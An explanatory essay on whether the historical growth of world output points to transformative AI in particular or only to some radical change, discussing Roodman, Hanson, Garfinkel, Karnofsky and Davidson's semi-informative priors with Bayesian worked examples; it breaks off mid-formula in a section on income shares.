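# Does an unusual economic era point to AI, or only to some radical change?

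## What is unusual about the present economy, and what people infer from it

The growth record is the estimated size and growth rate of the world economy from prehistory to today. Economists usually measure that size as gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. For most of the past ten thousand years, GWP grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Over the past two centuries it has grown by a few per cent a year, which people in rich countries now take for granted. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) think this is a mistake, because growth this fast is recent and cannot continue for long by historical standards. They offer this as an answer to readers who find world-changing AI too strange to expect. The same facts might fit other upheavals, or a plain slowdown, just as well, so it matters what the record contains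 and which step of the argument connects it to AI.

### What the record contains

Nobody kept accounts of the world economy in 5000 BCE, so estimates of output in early periods multiply rough population figures by an income near subsistence. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above that level. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) starts his series for world output in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people at $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The series ends at about $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000.

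In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that world output doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Before farming, the human population took roughly 250,000 years to double. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* divides the last two millennia into individual doublings of output, using estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the following ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling, which ended in 1975, is the fastest on record. The next took 20 years and the one after that took even longer, so growth is now somewhat slower than it was at its peak.

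Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) reports that income per person in the countries at the technological frontier has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up and some signs of slowing down. Growth in total world output, however, has accelerated over the past ten thousand years. In the data Roodman uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Extending the income trend gives a 21st century much like the 20th, while naively extending the output trend gives 30% annual growth within a few decades. Davidson puts some weight on both, more on the income trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more on the output trend for longer horizons.

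### Why the present rate cannot last

The claim that the present era must end comes from a short calculation. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), adapts it from the blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. In 8,200 years it doubles some 234 times:

1.02^8200 ≈ 2^234 ≈ 3 × 10^70

For comparison, Karnofsky takes the highest estimate he can find for the mass of the Milky Way and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, which gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms. Each atom would then have to support five or six economies the size of today's. Other galaxies couldn't help, because nothing travels fast enough to leave this one in 8,200 years. The 2% growth rate is also cautious, since it matches growth in the richest countries and the world as a whole has grown faster. At 3%, the economy reaches the same size in about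 5,500 years.

One could object that growth does not require more matter, since a richer world might produce better things from the same atoms. Karnofsky grants that technology might one day support several present-day civilisations per atom. He seems right that this would itself be a transformation beyond anything in human history. So either growth of a few per cent a year stops, or life becomes unrecognisable while it continues.

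The calculation's weakness is that it barely limits when growth must slow. Growth could continue at 2% a year for another three thousand years and then fade away without contradicting the arithmetic. Karnofsky also cites a version based on energy, which sets a tighter limit. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it will equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Even that limit is too distant to settle the dispute about AI, which concerns this century.

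Karnofsky sees three ways for the era to end. In stagnation, the world runs short of new ideas and resources, and growth falls to nearly zero. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it reaches physical limits. An economy that doubles every year could do so for at most 250 years, and one that doubles every month for at most 20 years. In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or sets civilisation back so far that it never regains today's growth. He does not think gradual stagnation is the most likely of the three, because the past curve shows growth speeding up, so his view depends heavily on the curve's true shape.

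### Roodman's smooth curve

Roodman, who did this work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, treats the whole record as one long acceleration. The idea is that growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger:

annual growth rate = s × GWP^B

If B is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth and every doubling takes equally long, but if B is above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's estimates, implies a B of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. At 0.5, an economy now growing by 1% a year takes 59 years to double, then 41, then 29, and infinitely many doublings take only 200 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

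People have made embarrassing predictions of such dates before, some of them deliberately. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of early October 2026 that date is five weeks away, and the population growth rate has been falling since 1968. Some accelerating curves also never reach infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity A that grows at the rate A × log(A), which speeds up forever but stays finite at every date.

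Roodman added randomness. He built a model in which plagues, wars and lucky inventions push the economy off its path, fitted it to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and ran it forward thousands of times. He had hoped that chance would make infinity avoidable, but the median run still reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. Davidson used the same model for a more useful estimate, the year when growth would first exceed 30%, his threshold for "explosive growth". The median is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

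Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate before that point. He also tested it against the past by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the runs. When he repeated the test for later dates, actual output was above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but low in the simulated range at all four data points since 1990. The model's smooth curve therefore rises too slowly for the industrial revolution and too fast for recent decades.

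The recent miss is the one that should worry a forecaster. Davidson attributes it to the demographic transition, which began around 1880, when rising income in the richest countries started to go with fewer children. He argues that this broke the ideas feedback loop, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas. If he is right, the 2043 median depends on a loop that has not operated in rich countries for about 140 years. The median still shows how steep the old trend was, but it is a poor guide to when the next acceleration will come.

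### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the record of economic growth into "growth modes", long periods with a roughly constant doubling time, separated by switches to much faster growth. In the May 2000 version, the fit he prefers has three modes.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world product | Began to dominate | Doublings it added |
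|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row looks odd, since world output has never doubled that quickly. Hanson argues that industry complements farming instead of replacing it, so the transition is slow and was still under way when he wrote. A simpler fit gives industry the familiar 15-year doubling time, but it requires an extra growth mode with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson struggles to interpret.

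Hanson's preferred version overestimated recent growth. It gives the old and new modes equal weight in about 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year and rising. In Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double up to 2019, which is less than 4% a year. But Hanson also tested his models on data up to 1900. The simpler fit then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred one predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the changeover too late.

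In the 2008 article, Hanson notes that past switches multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. After another such switch, the economy would take between a week and a month to double. To estimate when that might happen, he compares the number of doublings in each era. Hunting had nine, farming had seven and industry has had ten so far, which would make the next switch overdue. If he uses the growth of animal brains before humans as the comparison (16 doublings), the date moves to about 2075.

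These startling numbers come from only two switches, or three if brains are included. Economic eras need not last a similar number of doublings, and a sample of two could not show that they do. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

### Garfinkel's doubts

Both readings depend on the early numbers being roughly right. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of those numbers to test a claim from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer claimed that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted a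 curve to the population series up to 1700, he could not exclude plain exponential growth, because the exponent that plays the role of B was somewhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. The better-grounded archaeological data, if anything, fit the smooth curve slightly badly.

Garfinkel is confident only that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution. He thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend does, so he sees less reason than others do to expect another explosion in growth.

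In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the numbers for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use. But he pointed out that discarding them also discards some of the main evidence against the smooth curve, and that the data after 1500, the best available, show acceleration. He also argued that a model made of three separate exponentials has more adjustable parts than a single curve, so any particular version of it should start with a lower probability. Garfinkel answered that a transition spread over a few centuries would also produce acceleration after 1500. He added that separate eras seem natural to him because he finds the lives of foragers, farmers and factory workers so different.

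Some evidence for the smooth account does not depend on ancient output figures. Kremer compared five regions that had long been cut off from each other, and their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. Five regions is a small sample, though, and Davidson mentions that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could also explain some of the ranking.

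Garfinkel's critique weakens the forecast less than one might expect. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says that another explosion would still be plausible if history were a series of separate growth modes, though his case would be somewhat weaker. Davidson adds that anyone who believes in step changes has to explain why there should be no more of them. Christiano, who defends the smooth curve, sums up the historical evidence on whether growth will accelerate as "maybe, maybe not", a view Garfinkel could probably accept.

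People also disagree about how to measure time when estimating the chance of another great acceleration in growth. Two in about a hundred centuries suggest a 2% chance per century. But Christiano measures time in doublings of output, because a larger economy changes more in a year. On Hanson's figures, there has been one acceleration per seven to nine doublings. If output doubles every 20 years, the 21st century contains five doublings, and the chance is about one half. The data do not show which measure is right. Christiano does think, however, that decades of slowing growth should by now have raised everyone's probability of stagnation.

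### Transformative AI and explosive growth

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term in roughly this way. Others are more specific. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Davidson set out to check, means AI that raises GWP growth to 20 or 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Karnofsky means AI that brings about "a new, qualitatively different future", in particular systems he calls PASTA, which can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

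Explosive growth, by contrast, is growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year from any cause. Fusion power or a surge in the number of exceptionally gifted people would count if it raised growth above that rate. A forecast of explosive growth is therefore a forecast of transformative AI only with the added claim that AI would be the cause.

### The sceptical prior and Karnofsky's reply

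Many people give transformative AI a very low prior, which is the probability they assign it before considering the evidence in question. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), says this was his first reaction too. He explains the economic reason for it: the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for over 200 years, PASTA might mean growth of 100% a year or more, and "the world simply doesn't change that fast". On this view, if AI were about to revolutionise everything, growth ought to be rising already, but it was stagnating in the most developed economies.

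Another version of the argument does not rely on economics. Humans have existed for somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If they exist for as many more, the chance that any given century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

Some experts share the sceptics' doubts. In the survey of long-run growth forecasts that Davidson found most useful, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, though the organisers showed them only 20th-century data and did not ask about explosive growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for signs of a coming acceleration in economic data and estimated that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that much of the research connecting AI to productivity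 comes from economists trying to explain why productivity growth has slowed, which is awkward for those who expect a transformation.

Karnofsky's reply is spread over his essay and the pieces it builds on. Laid out in order, it runs as follows.

1. The feeling that a forecast is "too wild" usually rests on some simple way of looking at the past that makes the forecast improbable. Here it is two centuries of steady growth.
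2. Two centuries are a small part of the record. Over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.
3. The present rate can last about 80 more centuries at most, so this is one of the fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. An average century is the wrong comparison.
4. If the old acceleration resumed, it would bring explosive growth around the middle of this century. The lack of acceleration over the past 200 years may be a "blip".
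5. So, even before anyone looks at AI in detail, "transformative AI - or something equally momentous" is somewhat likely this century.
6. Serious work on AI began only around 1956. A few decades without success say little about the next few.
7. So careful estimates of when transformative AI will arrive can be credible, even if they involve guesswork, and do not have to overcome an enormous burden of proof.

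Steps 2 and 3 are solid, and they answer the view that 2% growth is a law of nature. Step 4 is much weaker, given Roodman's own tests and Garfinkel's archive work. Karnofsky presents it as perspective, not as his main forecast.

The argument moves from radical change in general to AI in particular between steps 5 and 7. The conclusion about the century covers transformative AI "or something equally momentous", but Karnofsky has dropped the second half of that phrase by the time he discusses which forecasts to believe. Only step 6 is about AI, and it doesn't use the growth record. It draws on an earlier report that forecasts human-level AI based only on how long people had tried to build it, how much effort they had spent, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The report's best guesses are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own figures for transformative AI are more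 than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The difference between 20% and two thirds has to come from evidence about AI itself, as he acknowledges. His essay is about how strong that evidence needs to be, and he leaves the evidence for later posts.

Roodman takes the same step when he writes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, "the most plausible channel being AI". His forecasting model has a single variable, gross world product, so his reason for naming AI must come from outside the model.

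## The view that the growth record supports some radical change but no particular one

Neither Roodman's model nor the output figures he fitted it to include any particular technology. So someone can accept that the present era is unusual, expect it to end dramatically, and still have no opinion about AI. On this view, the growth record is a reason to expect upheaval of some kind, and anyone who names a cause needs a separate argument for it. This distinction makes a large difference to the probabilities.

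### Raising a probability and choosing between causes

"Support" has two senses. Evidence supports a claim in the first sense if it makes the claim more probable than before. It supports a claim over a rival if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when the rival is. Suppose a shopkeeper arrives to find her window smashed. A burglary and a stray football are both now more probable than they were the night before. But unless the two would break the window differently, the broken glass doesn't help her choose between them, and she needs other evidence, such as whether money is missing from the till.

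Bayes' rule keeps the two senses apart. For any hypotheses A and B and any evidence E:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. If this ratio equals one, the evidence does not change the odds between A and B, even if it makes both far more probable.

The growth record's likelihood ratio for AI against another technology of similar power looks close to one. The record lists estimated populations and incomes up to today, and output in 1400 or 1820 would be the same whether the next acceleration came from AI or nanotechnology. An argument that past accelerations had a particular cause, which AI would bring back and other technologies would not, needs a theory of growth that the output figures do not supply. Hanson sets conditions of this sort for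 any technology that might start a new growth mode.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the way they change matters. Suppose that someone who has never looked at long-run growth gives a 1% chance to a transformation through AI this century, 1% to a transformation through some other technology, 8% to a slowdown or collapse, and 90% to business as usual. She then studies the growth record and decides that it is ten times as likely under each of the first three possibilities as under business as usual.

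To update, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 10, 10, 80 and 90, and divides each result by their total, 190. Later she comes across evidence about AI itself that is ten times more likely if AI is going to transform the world than under any of the other three possibilities, and she repeats the calculation.

| Possibility for this century | Prior | After the growth record | After the evidence about AI as well |
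|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation through AI | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Transformation through another technology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Slowdown or collapse | 8% | 42% | 29% |
| Business as usual | 90% | 47% | 32% |

The first update on the growth record makes an AI transformation five times as probable. It raises the probability of a transformation from fusion power or nanotechnology by the same factor, so the two remain equally probable. Slowdown or collapse is still eight times as probable as an AI transformation.

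A more dramatic record would not help much. She gave ten percentage points to change of any kind and one of those to AI, so AI could not rise above 10% even if the record were impossible under business as usual. The two technologies also stay tied however she treats a slowdown. If she thinks the record fits a slowdown no better than it fits business as usual, both AI and its technological rival rise to 8.5%.

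Still, the growth record is part of the reason the later evidence raises the probability of AI to 36%. Without the record, the same evidence would have raised it from 1% to only about 9%. The record makes this difference because it had already made business as usual, the main alternative to AI, much less likely. Karnofsky uses the record in roughly this way in his reply to sceptics. The view is therefore easiest to defend if its proponents accept that the record increases the effect of evidence about AI, and deny only that the record is itself a reason to pick AI.

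### Is the record evidence at all?

The example assumed that the growth record is ten times more likely if this century brings radical change. It is hard to say where that number could come from, because all four possibilities are about the future, and what happens in 2070 cannot affect how much grain people harvested in 1400.

Past acceleration and a future explosion could still have a common cause. If growth follows the kind of process that Roodman modelled, both are likely, so the growth record is evidence for that process and therefore for an explosion. If Garfinkel is right that the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, the record is about equally likely whether or not another transition is coming, and the likelihood ratio is close to one. A ratio of ten is therefore reasonable only for someone who already finds it fairly convincing that growth follows Roodman's kind of process.

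The record can also change the prior. Karnofsky gives an example of how a prior makes a claim sound "too wild". If a founder says that her company will be the next Google, listeners think of the many start-ups that didn't become Google and want to know what is different about hers. The comparison sets both a starting probability and a burden of proof.

The starting probability depends heavily on which centuries this one is compared with. Karnofsky estimates a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. That looks far too high when compared with all the centuries of human existence, and if humanity spreads through the galaxy for billions of years, the starting probability falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky prefers to ask when people will launch a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy. He thinks it reasonable to expect this within the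 next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for the launch. He accepts that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. He justifies some of the difference by the growth record and by how recently people began working on AI.

The record seems better suited to this second use. It mainly shows that steady growth of a few per cent is a poor default, because growth has followed that pattern for only two centuries. But someone who has already used the record to choose a prior would count the same facts twice by then multiplying by ten. Most educated people know about the industrial revolution, so the probability they give to radical change likely already reflects some of the record. Under either use, the record supports AI no more than rival technologies, because past economic upheavals make another one less surprising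 whatever its cause.

### The gap in timing

Forecasts of transformative AI are mostly about this century, whereas growth at 2% a year would not reach its limit for 82 centuries. If one knew only that the present era must end within that time and spread the probability evenly, the chance of it ending in any given century would be about 1.2%. That covers every kind of ending, so if explosion, stagnation and collapse are equally likely, the chance of an explosion is 0.4% per century, and AI is only one of the technologies that could cause it. The limit based on energy use is 2,500 years away, which raises the total chance of an ending to only 4% per century.

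An even spread is also only one way to express ignorance. The limit is a latest possible date and gives no reason to think the end will come early. Karnofsky compares the present to a plane speeding down a runway that will soon run out. By his own arithmetic, there could be 82 centuries of runway left, so although takeoff may still be near, the length of the runway is not a reason to expect it.

Karnofsky relies on acceleration to get from "eventually" to "this century", and he sees it in science as well as in economic output. In *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins four million years ago with stone tools, 553 of the 654 pages cover the period after 1500. He concedes that reference books may favour the recent past, but thinks the overall impression is right. It is hard to deny that science has sped up since antiquity, but a forecast about this century depends on whether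 growth is still speeding up now, and the record gives much less support for that.

### Vinding's slow decline

Karnofsky expects the world to speed up, come to a stop or do "something else weird". The philosopher Magnus Vinding objects that growth rates could instead keep falling very gradually, as they have for the past five or six decades. People would keep getting richer at roughly the pace they are used to, but each year's gain would be smaller in percentage terms.

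Karnofsky says growth at today's rate must end, and it could do so gradually, without any generation living through an upheaval. If growth fell steadily from 3% to 1% over a century, the economy would still end the century about seven times larger. If growth began at 3% and halved every hundred years, the economy would level off at roughly 75 times its present size. That world would be very rich but nowhere near running out of atoms.

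This could fairly be called a slow version of the stagnation on Karnofsky's list, but that doesn't show that the record points to something radical. In the invented example, "slowdown or collapse" rose from 8% to 42%, and a good part of that 42% might belong to a future that few people would call radical. The limit on growth supports only the weaker claim that today's growth rate will not last forever.

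Vinding also argues from the data that the highest growth rates may already be behind us. He measures growth by doublings of the economy instead of by calendar years. By his estimates, the world economy was growing by about 6% a year in 1965. It has doubled three times since then and now grows at only a little over half that rate. Earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from rare fluctuations.

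Karnofsky replies that he agrees the slowdown is important and has allowed for it. He attributes it partly to the demographic transition, and he thinks a technology that did the work of additional people could bring back the old acceleration. He presents an explosion as one possible future, not as something the past strongly implies. Vinding answers that population doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because the number of innovations per person has fallen too. One graph he cites shows a fivefold drop and draws on a history of science by Asimov, apparently the book whose pages Karnofsky counted. The two uses of the book are compatible, since discoveries can become more frequent while each person makes fewer of them, but they encourage very different forecasts.

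Three doublings are not many, and the fall in birth rates explains at least some of what Vinding found. His argument does not rule out an explosion, and he does not claim that it does. Karnofsky's remarks in the same exchange seem more telling. He is the person best known for using the growth record to defend AI forecasts, but he said that based on current economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century far below 50%, perhaps at 5 to 10%. His main reason for a higher figure is his analysis of AI in particular.

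### A prior based on years of effort

If the growth record does not point to AI in particular, the history of attempts to build it might. Davidson (2021) takes this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the Open Philanthropy report that gave Karnofsky a starting probability for AI, before considering any detailed evidence about AI progress. Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and whether it had succeeded. He then asks what that person should believe about AGI in 2021.

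Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson applies it to AI by treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, so each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. After 64 failed years, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance of success by 2036.

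But Laplace's rule begins from complete ignorance, which in this case is absurd. It implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have started much lower. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If that chance is 1/N and the field has failed for n years, then in his standard version:

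chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

The second formula comes from multiplying the chances of failure in each year, where nearly all the terms cancel, and subtracting the product from one. If the first-year chance is 1/300 and 64 years have passed without AGI by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

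To choose the first-year chance, Davidson looks for past cases that resemble AGI. He thinks the most informative are ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for people remembering successes better than failures, he cautiously estimates 1/300, which implies a 25% chance in the first century of work. Unsolved mathematical conjectures give about 1/170, though he doubts that they have much in common with AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

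He also compares AGI with past developments that transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two, allows for the faster pace of modern technology, and gets a chance of about 1 in 130 per year for another. He uses this only as an upper limit for AGI, because AGI in particular must be less likely than some transformative development. The history of upheavals can therefore limit the probability of AI, but it doesn't show how much of the total probability of upheaval AI should get.

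Davidson combines several versions of the rule, some of which count researchers or computation instead of years, and gives 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. This produces the central estimates for AGI that Karnofsky quotes, 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious or generous assumptions give a range of 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model to general readers. A commenter on the forum version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the first-trial probability useless because there was no clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI. But a forecaster can set this probability without picturing a particular attempt in 1956, by estimating how likely a field of this kind is to succeed in its first hundred years and working back to the yearly chance that fits. That estimate is still a judgement about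 how hard AGI is, and the rest of the forecast depends on it.

### The same rule applied to a rival

Applying this prior to another technology, such as nanotechnology, tests whether it favours AI. If the field of nanotechnology began in 1986, when K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule, then by 2026 it has had 40 years of failure and AI has had 70. Both have 74 years left in the century.

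| First-year chance | Success by 2100, field begun in 1956 | Success by 2100, field begun in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 30% | 35% |
| 1/300 | 17% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 6.5% | 6.6% |

With Davidson's preferred first-year chance, the two technologies are almost level, and nanotechnology is slightly ahead because it has failed for less time. Even a field founded today would get only 20%. A few decades without success barely change the estimate if one expects a technology to take about three centuries. The first-year chance, which varies down the table, makes far more difference than the age of the field, which varies across it. An advocate of AI would therefore have to argue that AI deserves a higher first-year chance than nanotechnology, and the age of the field doesn't support that claim.

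A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced the report, said that the prior should work equally well for other technologies of the same kind, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that extends life faster than people age.

Davidson also considers this problem in his Open Philanthropy report. As a check, he assumes that scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies. If the rule gave each one a high chance of success, it would predict many transformations. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 per decade, so he caps the first-year chance at about 1/100. He puts little trust in the exact numbers.

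Applying the same assumption to ten such technologies gives each a 17% chance of succeeding by 2100. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. The calculation is crude, since progress in one field often helps another and some of the ten might do little for economic growth. But it shows how someone could confidently expect a transformative technology this century and still think it probably won't be AI.

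The report also answers the worry that its method would give respectable odds to the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. It replies that no serious scientific field is working on these, that alchemists failed for centuries, and that there is much more reason to think them impossible than AGI, since the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist. These are good answers for the philosopher's stone, but they do much less to separate AI from other serious candidates for radical change. Physicists are trying to build fusion power stations, and the sun proves that fusion works. Advocates of nanotechnology point to living cells, which already assemble molecules.

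The growth record does have one legitimate use in this method: deciding how much ancient failures should count. A sceptic might say that people have tried to automate their work since at least 5000 BCE, which would add almost 7,000 years of failure and cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less because so little changed in it. When he weights each year by economic growth, the period from 5000 BCE to 1956 counts as only 220 modern years, and the chance rises to 2.7%. But this weighting discounts ancient failures at every old ambition, including travel to other planets and a cure for ageing, so it doesn't favour AI in particular.

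### Counting researchers and computation

The best reply in favor of AI is that the forecast should count research effort rather than calendar years. A year in which tens of thousands of people work on a problem should count for more than a year in which a handful do. In another version of the rule, Davidson treats each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. He sets the chances so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same forecast as it did when trials were calendar years. A field that grows faster goes through more trials each year and gets a higher forecast.

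He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. Accounting for that growth raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 7.9%. Under the same rule, a rival field of the same age that grew by only 3% a year would have a 3.2% chance of success, so counting researchers makes AI's chance about two and a half times the rival's.

The gap is wider when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. Computation had been getting cheaper for decades, and developers had recently begun to spend much more on it, so Davidson expected a great many trials before 2036. His central estimate on this definition is 15%, more than three times the calendar-year figure.

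These differences are real but less secure than they look. Estimates of the growth of AI research in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year, and at 3% AI has no advantage. The computation version also assumes that larger training runs drive progress towards AGI, which he calls an interesting hypothesis to consider. Someone forecasting a transformation through biotechnology could similarly count the number of genomes sequenced, which has also grown enormously. A fair comparison would need a reason to think that computation matters more to AI than sequencing does to biotechnology, and the rule cannot provide one.

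The rule also ignores everything about AI except how much effort has gone into it and whether AGI has arrived. Davidson says that for some people the most important evidence is what the rule excludes, namely how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching. He calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. It would fall by the same amount whether AI systems had improved greatly or not at all in the five years to the end of 2025.

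## The view that growth theory points to AI because labour is the limiting input

A theory of growth can explain why one technology would speed up the economy and another would not, but output figures alone cannot. Hanson and Davidson both use economic theory this way, and both conclude that the technology would be one that replaces human work. Hanson starts from the large share of the world's income that goes to labour, while Davidson starts from the fact that a growing economy can build more machines but no longer produces more workers. Hanson's argument is simpler, but on its own it explains only a one-off gain.

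### What Hanson required in 1998

Hanson, who began as a sceptic, asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power, which had been doubling about every two years. His answer depends on the worst investment that people still think worth making, because that investment sets the market rate of return. Savers fund the most promising projects first and stop when the next one offers less than they will accept. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of good projects doesn't improve the last one funded, so the market rate stays the same.

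Hanson argues that competition uses up most of the gain from the improved projects, so they do little to raise growth. Nobody owns the long-term right to colonise the Moon or to write the dominant operating system, so rivals race to be first. They start as soon as a project promises an ordinary return, even if it would have paid far more had everyone waited. A technology must therefore improve almost every form of capital to produce very fast growth.

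Bottlenecks make that hard. A bottleneck is an input that improves slowly and so limits total output, however fast the other inputs improve. Production needs land, raw materials, energy, specialised workers, legal judgments and official permits, among other things. If power stations could generate electricity for almost nothing, the economy would change little at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its delivery. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them was not falling much.

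Hanson concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to start very fast growth quickly, but that all new technologies together might produce it in about a century and a half. He asked anyone who expected more from a particular technology to explain, in standard economic terms, why it would meet his conditions.

### His answer in 2004 and 2008

Six years later, Hanson himself predicted that one kind of technology could do it. His new essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, suggested that robotics or artificial intelligence might start the next growth mode. The programmer Hal Finney (2004) circulated it in *Robin Hanson*, a post to the extropy-chat mailing list. Finney quoted the conclusion of Hanson's 1998 essay and asked how Hanson would reconcile the two.

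The new essay contains most of the answer. Hanson had found it hard to explain such growth by space colonisation or new energy sources, mainly because people spend little of their income on land and energy. About 70% of world income goes to human labour. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he put wages at about two thirds of income in rich countries. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each accounted for only a small percentage. He thought even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the American economy.

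The labour share helps AI meet the 1998 conditions. Nearly every investment project pays wages, so cheap machine workers would improve nearly every project, including the worst. They would also end the shortage of trained people, which Hanson had blamed for the limited effect of computers. Some tension remains, because his list of bottlenecks also included land, raw materials and permits, which machine workers would not quickly make plentiful. In 1998 he also thought that the economy needs a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies. The 2008 article partly addresses this by saying that training a machine worker would cost no more than a software update.

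Hanson also had to explain why machines have taken over human tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth. He argues that most tasks complement each other, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. When machines took over much of car assembly in the 1920s, the wages of machinists and car designers rose, while those of saddle makers and stable hands fell. So far, the rise in demand for complementary work has outweighed the loss of work to machines, which has kept human labour scarce and expensive. Hanson expects this to change once machines nearly match people's general abilities, because a small further improvement would then let them take over a vast number of tasks at once.

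### How much the income shares prove

A sector's income share, the fraction of all income that goes to it, limits how much the economy could gain if the sector's product became free. Suppose producers must combine everything in fixed proportions, as a baker does with flour and yeast. If a sector with income share s becomes free, the economy can move that sector's resources into everything else, and total output is multiplied by at most

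1 / (1 − s)

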